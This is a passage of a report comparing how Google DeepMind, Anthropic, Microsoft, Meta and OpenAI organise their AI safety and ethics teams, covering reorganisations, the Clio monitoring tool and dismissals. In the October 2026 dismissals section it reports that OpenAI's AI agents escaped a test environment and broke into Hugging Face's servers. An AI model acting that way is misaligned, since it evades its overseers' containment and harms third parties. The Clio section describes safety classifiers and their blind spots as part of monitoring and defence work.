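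Weidinger and colleagues also found in the report that most new evaluations needed several rounds of discussion between the model's developers and specialists in the harm being tested. They argued that tests during training can shape a model more than tests just before release, when much of the design is already settled. Both points support placing evaluators close to developers, as Google had said it was doing that same month.

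### The move to global affairs

Google then decided to move some of them away by transferring DeepMind's AI responsibility unit. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision in August 2026, after reviewing an internal email about it. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the transfer in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation.

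The unit's work covered both AI safety and AI ethics. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of Woo's article, the unit tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. The headlines reflect this mix, with DIGITIMES calling the unit a safety team and Shopifreaks calling it a responsibility team.

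Its members worried about their independence, because their new division, global affairs, is also responsible for lobbying and public policy. Their other main worry, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, was that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and so might not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

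Blueprint for Free Speech and Shopifreaks both relied on the *Journal*, so their agreement does not independently confirm the story. The account of the staff's fears comes from people who opposed the move, and colleagues who welcomed it had less reason to talk to a reporter. The refused transfer requests are stronger evidence of how seriously some members took the matter, since asking to transfer during a reorganisation has a downside for the person who asks.

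Testers can be independent of the people who build a model, or of the company's commercial and political interests. The holistic evaluation report treats the first kind of independence as a virtue in assurance tests. The transfer may increase that kind while reducing the second. Suppose the unit finds that heavy use of a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier, just as its new colleagues are lobbying against a bill on chatbots for minors. The developers would find it harder to pressure the researchers than before, but the lobbyists would have an obvious reason to want the study delayed.

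The more practical problem is access to developers. Assurance tests are run before release with their contents hidden from developers. They need little contact with those teams and might continue unchanged after the move, but development tests depend on that contact. If the staff's fears are right, the unit could still find faults in finished models but would have less chance to prevent them.

Google has tried a similar arrangement before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an article in *WIRED*, reports that an internal ethics-review team called RESIN had stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. In 2022, Google moved the team into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google said the change would centralise governance, while some members worried about how it would affect the direction of their work. Google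 later split the team up. This is only one precedent, and the break-up has several possible causes, so the move may not have led to it. But together with the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, it helps to explain why staff did not take the company's assurances on trust.

Less has changed officially. In late November 2026, the *Responsibility & Safety* page still listed King as vice president for responsibility and as a chair of the council that reviews DeepMind's research. Either that arrangement survived the transfer or the page was out of date. The day-to-day reporting line seems to have changed, since Google lists Kent Walker as president of global affairs and DeepMind has a separate head.

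### Using the transfer as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some people but not others, much as a deliberate experiment would. The transfer is especially useful as a natural experiment because management decided who moved and turned down those who asked to stay, which removes much of the initial selection effect. Some selection remains because the team did different work from the researchers who stayed.

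The results of the transfer are hard to interpret, mainly because it did not cleanly separate safety researchers from ethicists. The unit included both weapons testers and people who study chatbot users, and Google moved them together, away from model developers and other researchers in DeepMind.

Joint papers are the easiest outcome to measure. Suppose that, before the move, people in the responsibility unit wrote 10 papers a year with researchers who stayed in DeepMind, and that the researchers who stayed wrote 20 with one another. Two years later, the numbers are 4 and 16. Papers among those who stayed fell by a fifth, perhaps because the whole laboratory was publishing less. The same decline would have reduced the joint papers from 10 to 8, so the separation may account for the further drop from 8 to 4.

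That comparison still would not show whether ties between the two communities suffered more than other ties. To find out, researchers would have to classify people by what they published before the move. If an alignment researcher who stayed stops writing with a weapons tester who moved just as quickly as with an ethicist who moved, then distance is the cause and the difference between their fields adds nothing. Papers also appear months or years after the work begins, so researchers should count joint projects by the date they started.

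Measuring other effects would require records that only Google has. The most useful would show how early in training the unit tests each model, how often its findings lead developers to make changes, and who must approve its publications. Staff lists would show who resigned and whether their replacements came from research or policy. Staff surveys would show a change in hostility only if Google had included suitable questions before September.

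The timing makes the transfer's effects harder to measure. On 5 August, weeks before the transfer, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving, several other leading researchers had already left and the next flagship Gemini model was months late. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that the changes shocked staff in London, who wondered whether power was shifting to California. Any of these events might cause a fall in joint papers or morale. Comparing the people who moved with those who stayed corrects for troubles that affected both groups equally, but not for a change of leadership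 that suited one group better than the other.

Google moved responsibility teams into DeepMind in 2024 and moved one out in 2026, which allows a further check. If joint work rose after the first move and fell after the second, a general trend in AI research would be a poor explanation for both changes.

### Two philosophers who joined in 2026

In 2026 DeepMind hired two philosophers with ties to both communities. Henry Shevlin, who has written about machine consciousness, came from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote the comparison of safety and ethics papers with Gyevnár.

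DeepMind researchers had drawn on Kasirzadeh's work long before the appointment. Kasirzadeh co-wrote a typology of risks from text-to-image models for the 2023 AIES conference, and Weidinger and colleagues listed it among the research that guided their choice of tests before Gemini's launch. Kasirzadeh has also written about existential risk. The appointment is therefore decent evidence that DeepMind wanted someone who already worked on both ethics and safety, but it is little evidence that working there leads researchers to do both. Following a recruit who had published in only one of the two fields would be a better way to test that.

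## Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and the Anthropic Institute

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. For most of its history, Anthropic has also had a small Societal Impacts team that studies how AI affects people. In March 2026, it put this team and the researchers who test its models for dangerous abilities into the new Anthropic Institute, a few months before Google moved its responsibility unit out of DeepMind.

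### From one researcher to nine

Deep Ganguli was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI when OpenAI published its GPT-3 model in May 2020. The model convinced Ganguli that the effects on society would be immense, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, The Verge's profile of the team (Field, 2025). Jack Clark, a friend who had co-founded Anthropic, hired Ganguli to make sure that AI "interacts positively with people".

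Ganguli was at first the team's only member. Esin Durmus, who was interested in computer science, linguistics and how people influence each other's opinions, joined in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. Alex Tamkin became the third member. By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000.

Most of the team came from universities and non-profits. Saffron Huang had started a non-profit that sought public input into decisions about AI, and Kunal Handa had been a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts. Michael Stern wanted to combine safety and security with engineering and policy. Ganguli uses the term "team science" for people with different training working on the same problem, which he found hard to organise at Stanford.

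Anthropic, a company founded over safety, hired people whom a purely technical laboratory might have passed over, but the way it recruited them makes their later opinions of the company harder to interpret. Handa and Huang were both choosing between Anthropic and graduate school at MIT, and both worried that they would have less freedom at Anthropic than at a university to publish unflattering research about AI companies. Ganguli told them that Anthropic had let the team publish such findings. Candidates who did not believe this presumably went elsewhere, so those who joined would have trusted the company from the start.

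Durmus calls the team one of the most collaborative at Anthropic and says it often works with the safeguards, alignment and policy teams. The trust and safety staff, who enforce the company's rules on how people may use Claude, sit a couple of rows away and have a Slack channel where the team can send them concerns. In late 2024 the two groups worked together to address misuse of Claude in elections. Societal Impacts built the testing system and ran it periodically, and the trust and safety staff used the results to decide what to work on first.

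Trust and safety staff are not quite part of the AI safety community. They deal with spam, election interference and other abuse by users, which ethics researchers worry about too. Ethics researchers already have more in common with them than with people who study whether a model might deceive its developers, so sitting near them does less to bring the two fields together. Tamkin's career is better evidence of contact with AI safety researchers, since Tamkin left Societal Impacts for the alignment team around the end of 2025. Field reports that Tamkin went there to look for new ways of understanding Anthropic's models and to make them safer for users. A shared workplace might well cause this kind of move, but Tamkin is only one person and may already have been interested in alignment.

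### How Clio groups conversations

Before Claude's launch, the team tested models and tried to predict how people would use them. Afterwards millions of people were using Claude, and the team had no way of seeing what for. Reading their conversations would have invaded their privacy and exposed staff to distressing material, and there were far too many to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool the team built instead. It works in four steps:

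1. A language model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar topics. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters around central points.
3. A language model examines sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
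4. Clio arranges the thousands of clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start at writing assistance and work down to help with a dark comedy.

Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information, including details that would identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the clusters that analysts could see.

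This is a test result, not a guarantee. Mathematical privacy guarantees are hard to apply to summaries written in ordinary language, so the designers relied on several imperfect layers of protection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by outside researchers on extracting private information from such summaries, challenges the claim that these layers are enough.

To check Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Real conversations move between topics and are probably harder to sort. Running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

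### What Anthropic's safety classifiers had missed

Anthropic's existing classifiers, programs that flag harmful conversations, were poor at detecting abuse that is visible only across many accounts. An interviewee told Platformer in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that asking for keywords for a blog is fine, and becomes abuse only when someone does it for free across large numbers of accounts. Clio grouped such requests into one cluster, and in September 2024 staff traced them to a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. They removed the network. Clio also led them to accounts reselling access to Claude, and to others using the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

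The team then used Clio to look for errors in the classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They had flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people who wanted help with a résumé, apparently because résumés are full of personal details.

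Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be Claude's mistakes. A conversation the classifiers missed did not necessarily cause harm, because Claude may have refused the request.

The project changed what the company does. Field writes that Anthropic stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse, and Miles McCain, who built the tool, says Clio became an important part of safety monitoring. Teams across the company now use it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, adds that after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, staff used the tool to look for harms that testing before the launch had not covered. These accounts of its adoption come from people who built or sell the system, and they include no figures on whether the classifiers missed less afterwards.

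Clio began as a way of finding out how people use AI, and it became a safety tool. Research on ordinary use doesn't require knowing who wrote what, but staff cannot ban a spammer without identifying the account. When staff run Clio for safety, they therefore leave out the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace results to individual accounts. An ethics researcher who studies surveillance could reasonably accept the research runs and object to the safety runs. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a tool like this. They consulted specialists in privacy, safety and civil liberties, and expanded their tests in other languages as a result.

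Clio is also poor at finding rare events because it detects patterns across many conversations. It would probably miss one person seeking help with a biological weapon, the kind of case that worries catastrophic-risk researchers most. The two communities' joint work through Clio is therefore mainly on frequent harms, where their concerns were already close.

### The exercise in writing a chatbot's rules

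The team's best-known project with outsiders began in March 2023, when Huang and the other co-founder of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project approached Anthropic. Field reports that together they asked a random sample of about 1,000 Americans to discuss how a chatbot should behave and to draw up rules for it. Anthropic compared the public's rules with its own "constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should act, and made some changes.

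The exercise dealt with whose values an AI system should follow, the question on which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the two fields most likely to meet. Asking a random sample of people is one way to answer it, but the answer depends on whom the organisers sample. Durmus's first paper at Anthropic had warned that chatbots' opinions "may not equitably represent diverse global perspectives", and a sample of Americans does not solve that problem.

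Huang joined Anthropic in 2024, after the project. In this case the collaboration led to the shared workplace, so anyone who counted joint work by colleagues without checking the dates would wrongly attribute the collaboration to the workplace.

### Three teams in one institute

The Anthropic Institute opened in March 2026 with about 30 people. Anthropic said in its launch statement that the Institute would bring together and expand three teams: Societal Impacts; the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Clark gave up running public policy to lead the Institute as Head of Public Benefit.

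The Anthropic Institute had three prominent founding hires. Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind, came to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, was to study how AI could reshape economic activity. Zoë Hitzig had studied the social and economic effects of AI at OpenAI and left after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig was to connect the economic research to model training. The appointments broadened the staff towards law and economics, but Anthropic did not describe any of the three as a specialist in fairness or discrimination.

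The Institute brought Societal Impacts closer to safety researchers who measure dangerous capabilities, but not to those who study whether models pursue the wrong goals, because the alignment team stayed outside the Institute.

In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda, which has four sections.

| Section of the agenda | Team most closely linked to it | One of its questions |
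|---|---|---|
| Economic diffusion | Economic Research | How will people become experts if AI does the junior work? |
| Threats and resilience | Frontier Red Team | Will AI favour attackers over defenders in cyber and biological conflict? |
| AI systems in the wild | Societal Impacts | What happens to beliefs when many people consult the same few models? |
| AI-driven research and development | None named | Who should be able to slow AI that is speeding up its own development? |

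The teams mostly kept their own questions, but some topics appear in unexpected places. Surveillance, a long-standing concern of ethics researchers, is in the threats section, which is linked to the red team. The Societal Impacts section includes questions that safety researchers also ask, about how to govern autonomous agents and how far AI can oversee other AI. No heading covers fairness, bias or discrimination, although the Societal Impacts team had earlier published work on discrimination. The closest questions are economic ones about who gets access to AI and how to share the gains.

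The published work looks similar to the agenda. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page still listed the three teams separately, each with its own output. The red team's page, *Frontier Red Team*, featured work on software vulnerabilities and the spread of cyber capabilities. The economists had built a model for *Scenarios for our Economic Future* that lets readers enter their own forecasts of AI progress and see what the US economy might look like in 2030. The Societal Impacts page featured a study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users want from AI and fear about it, and a pilot that gave outside researchers access to aggregate data on how people use Claude.

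One Societal Impacts project comes closer to merging the two subjects. The team analysed millions of interactions with AI agents to learn how much autonomy people grant them, how this changes with experience and whether the agents' actions are risky. Human control over autonomous systems is a central safety topic, and the researchers studied it by observing users. The project is evidence that a topic has crossed between the two communities, but it is weaker evidence of the Institute's influence, because the team had been working with safety staff for years. Overall, the arrangement resembles what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence.

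The Institute's size since the launch is less clear, because Anthropic's research pages list each team's publications but not its staff. Clark expected the headcount to double every year, which would bring it to about 60 by March 2027. The company as a whole has grown faster. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), more than twice the figure in the profile from ten months earlier. An Institute of 60 people would be about 1 per cent of a workforce that size.

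### Freedom to publish and influence over products

Ganguli describes the team's job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons to keep quiet, and says that in four years the leadership never failed to support it. The Clio paper offers some evidence for this. It reported that Anthropic's own classifiers had missed explicit content, and McCain was surprised at how open the company let the researchers be.

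However, the team's work needs the company's approval. Field could not see the researchers' desks, even in a photograph, and public relations staff stayed throughout the visit. Members who had doubts about their employer would probably not have shared them in those conditions. Outsiders can likewise read only the papers that Anthropic approved, and cannot know whether it held any back.

The Clio findings were also fairly easy for Anthropic to admit. It had already removed the spam network when it announced the discovery, and the episode made its monitoring look good. A harder test would be a finding that the company could not easily fix, for instance that people who confide in Claude every day become lonelier. The team planned to study emotional reliance on chatbots, so it may produce such a finding. Field also points to political pressure. The Trump administration regularly attacks companies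 for caring about social problems, and an unwelcome report could upset Anthropic's dealings with the administration.

When the Institute opened, Clark gave a commercial argument for openness, as Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. Clark argued that businesses buy from companies they trust, so Anthropic sees safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center". This gives the company a reason to fund the work even when money is short, but a weaker reason to publish something that would make customers trust it less. Clark responded to that worry by saying that the founders share a belief in disclosure and that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, can pursue aims other than profit. The Institute has no fixed share of the company's computing power. Anthropic allocates that power week by week, except for its largest training runs,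 and Clark did not expect conflicts.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives a small example of how a company can use such research. In the foreword, Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei cites the 81,000-user study and mentions a lawyer who began reading *Hamlet* and a worker who had time to cook with a parent. The study also asked what people feared AI might do, but the foreword's examples from it are all happy ones. Anthropic did publish the fears too, so the foreword quotes the study selectively but the company did not suppress the findings.

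The team's members were less satisfied with their influence over products than with their freedom to publish. In the 2025 profile, most said they would like Anthropic to use their research more, to improve both its models and products such as the Claude chatbot. They also had more ideas than time. Ganguli met the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discussed how the team could influence products more. But Ganguli did not speak regularly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei once wrote to suggest a study of AI's economic effects, not knowing that the team was already discussing one. That study became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude across the economy. The episode is consistent with a team that is free to choose its subjects but has only loose ties to decision-makers.

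The team's official purpose has since moved in the direction its members wanted. Anthropic now says the team uses what it learns to improve models and products, by changing Claude's behaviour and developing new evaluations. This does not necessarily give the researchers power to delay or alter a release, and employers differ widely on whether they grant it. The economists have a similar ambition. Their head, Peter McCrory, told a forum at Harvard in September 2026 that they were exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not".

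### How far the team belongs to the AI ethics community

The Societal Impacts team's research topics are a good reason to include it in this report. It has studied discrimination, elections, whose opinions chatbots reflect, and how AI affects people's relationships. Many of its members have backgrounds suited to both ethics and technical conferences.

The Societal Impacts team's approach is further from that of AI ethics researchers. Much ethics research is about who holds power over AI and whether a company should build a system at all, and some of its best-known authors object to the concentration of power in a few firms. The team measures how people use a product that Anthropic has already decided to sell. Durmus described the attraction of the job as "building safe AI that can benefit everyone", which is close to how Anthropic describes its mission. The Clio paper cites ethics frameworks,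 including Weidinger's, but says that they often lack grounding in how people really use AI, and offers Clio as a remedy. It also cites a well-known argument from safety researchers that AI safety needs social scientists.

The team is probably best described as social scientists and engineers who study many of the ethics community's subjects at a safety company. If so, its good relations with neighbouring teams are weak evidence about hostility between the safety and ethics communities, because people who joined Anthropic believing in its mission had less to quarrel about. Critics of the AI industry who took jobs there anyway would make a better comparison.

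## Teams broken up at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Google and Anthropic moved whole teams when they reorganised in 2026, which kept colleagues together. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had already closed five teams that worked on the harms of AI between March 2023 and February 2026. Two of these teams were from the ethics community and three were closer to the safety community. Most of the people whose destinations are known moved to other teams in the same company.

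### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI set the company's AI principles, but product staff often could not see how to apply them. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm their work might do.

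In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told the team at a meeting that top executives wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused and said the team was "evolving" because its work would move from a central hub into the product teams. The company's reasons are unusually well documented because Platformer had a recording of the meeting. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 layoffs.

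Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in responsibility work was growing. Platformer counted three groups there still working on the risks of AI but did not identify any of them as an alignment team. Microsoft's partner OpenAI employed many safety researchers, but they were not the ethics team's colleagues.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta's team included people from civil rights, engineering, AI research and policy, according to CoinGeek. It worked on the same subjects as the ethics community. Meta said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* that it was continuing to invest in the team's work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

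Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in mid-November 2023. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reports that most members went to the generative AI product group and some to AI infrastructure. Others had lost their jobs earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesperson, said the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

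Meta had moved its Responsible AI team before. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes a reorganisation that put AI teams under product departments, because the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, thought a single AI division struggled to turn research into products. The developers of advertising and recommendation systems joined product engineering. Responsible AI, which was supposed to reduce bias in the company's models, went to a department that made tools for non-profits, so the move did not necessarily bring the team closer to the systems it was meant to improve.

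It is unclear how many people from the safety community Meta employed at the time. In its summit statement, Meta credited its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory with a decade of work on "safer AI systems", but that phrase could mean almost any effort to prevent harm.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20 per cent promise

OpenAI reorganised its teams in 2023, after its head of trust and safety left. techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) lists the three teams that took over. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the models' risks, and Superalignment looked for ways to align AI that surpasses human intelligence. Superalignment clearly belonged to the safety community.

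OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Many safety researchers left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of people working on AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to about 16.

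When OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company then had. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and its leaders repeatedly refused requests for chips. Leike complained publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment.

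The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent or 5 per cent a year for four years. If the company had 100 units of computing power a year when it made the promise, the team would be due 80 units over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second. A team that received 4 units a year would get 16 in total, far short of the first target but close to the second.

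A budget well below 20 per cent therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are better evidence that the team lacked resources it needed, and Leike supported that account under his own name. The claim that OpenAI never kept the promise comes from anonymous sources, and only the company's allocation records could confirm or refute it.

### Two smaller teams at OpenAI

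OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives the date but not the company's reason or where the other members went. Brundage was concerned about both AI safety and AI ethics. In a farewell statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that AI companies cut corners on preventing biased outputs as well as catastrophes.

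OpenAI set up the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and had disbanded it by February 2026. Its seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam left the company in July 2026.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI's mission alignment team did. Platformer says it promoted the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description of a team that kept AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". TNW calls it Superalignment's successor, but if Platformer is right, its work had little in common with technical alignment research. Of the three teams, it is the least certain to count as a safety team.

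The ethics community had a very small presence at OpenAI. Chloé Bakalar, previously chief ethicist at Meta, became OpenAI's head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026, when the company had roughly 4,500 employees, according to *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information. A person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement (*OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*). OpenAI responded that ethics has no single owner there because several research teams build it into their models.

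### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three denied in an open letter that they had mishandled information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they addressed the letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee.

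OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

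Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Balesni had been working on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

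Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing assigned safety work. OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, they were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time. Strict enforcement of secrecy rules would explain both episodes, but so would selective enforcement against critics. The best way to tell which occurred would be to see how OpenAI treated product staff who shared similar material with outsiders.

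### Whether companies shed ethics staff and protect safety staff

In 2023, Microsoft and Meta closed their ethics teams, and OpenAI announced its Superalignment safety team. This gave some reason to believe that companies were cutting ethics staff while protecting safety staff. But OpenAI later closed Superalignment and dismissed several safety researchers, which is strong evidence against the general claim.

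Counting closed teams is a poor test anyway, because a company can only close teams it has. Neither Microsoft nor Meta is known to have had an alignment team as large as Superalignment, and OpenAI had only one dedicated ethicist.

The staff numbers are also hard to compare. Microsoft's ethics team shrank by 77 per cent, from about 30 people to seven, before it closed. The number of AGI safety staff at OpenAI fell by 47 per cent. But most of the people who left Microsoft's team stayed at Microsoft, while the OpenAI figure covers people who left the company, many by choice. A fair comparison would follow everyone who held an ethics or safety post on a given date and record who was still doing that work two years later, with other employees as a baseline.

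The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI keeps refilling its safety posts but leaves ethics posts empty. When its head of safety systems left in July 2026, OpenAI named an interim successor at once, but it did not replace Bakalar. This evidence covers only one company and one ethics post.

The two communities were also probably competing more with product development than with each other, if budgets inside a company are a fixed pool, as the distraction complaint assumes. Montgomery blamed the rush to ship OpenAI's models, and Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's list of neglected subjects included societal impact as well as alignment.

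### How the companies are organised in late 2026

OpenAI has put one person in charge of its safety teams and much of its research. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reports that the safety teams have answered to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, since July 2026. Saachi Jain runs safety systems under Glaese.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Engadget corrected its own story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), reporting that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. TNW noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the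 *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks, but differ mainly on whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

The public record for Microsoft and Meta is older. Platformer's account of Microsoft ends in March 2023, when the Office of Responsible AI set rules and former ethics staff worked elsewhere in the company. In May 2025 Meta split a large AI organisation into smaller teams, including one called AGI Foundations, and kept FAIR separate, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Meta has reorganised its AI teams so often that the Axios article cannot establish their structure in late 2026.

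### Spreading specialists out or keeping them together

Companies argue that specialists have more influence when they work beside the people building a product. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, and that safety teams needed an earlier role in decisions. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes had made a case for the 2024 merger, which moved Superalignment's researchers into the wider research division. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

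The argument is reasonable. Weidinger and colleagues had made a similar case at DeepMind for testing models early, and Bakalar told a conference that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre. But sharing responsibility among all staff works only if some of them have the expertise and time for it, and OpenAI then lost its only dedicated ethicist.

Critics object that dispersing a team removes a group that can disagree. According to TNW, they think a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay a product, than one that reports separately. A specialist in a product team may depend for promotion on a manager who wants to launch on time. Specialists working alone can also miss patterns. If three products each draw one complaint about the same kind of bias, three separate specialists may each dismiss theirs, whereas a central team would see all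 three.

Lawfare argued that the best explanation for OpenAI disbanding its Superalignment team was that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a company that did take the risk seriously might also want its safety researchers to work more closely with its models.

The objection also depends on central teams having had power to lose, and these two had little. In 2022 Microsoft's ethics team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could closely imitate living artists. It proposed blocking prompts that used their names and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries, although Microsoft said it had made changes in response to the memo. Superalignment could not get the chips it asked for. A separate team can record its objections, but it needs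 authority to make the company act on them.

OpenAI reorganised in 2026, and in August it slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. Having safety staff work close to research did not prevent that decision and may have prompted it, but OpenAI has not said who made it, so this case does not settle the argument either.

Specialists in product teams are well placed to influence the many small design choices. A separate group matters most when the right advice is to delay or cancel a launch, because product teams have the strongest reason to ignore that advice. A company can have both. Microsoft kept an office to write its rules and moved specialists towards its products, but it closed the team that had connected the two.

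## Societal-impact research at the UK AI Security Institute

Social scientists have worked beside safety researchers at the UK AI Security Institute since early 2024. They and university colleagues have run one of the largest experiments on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Researchers at the institute, unlike those at AI companies, are not under pressure to ship a product, but ministers set its remit, and in February 2025 they announced that it would not focus on bias.

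### What the institute does

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading AI models before and after release, brief policymakers and look for ways to reduce the risks. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release. According to its *About* page, the institute has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

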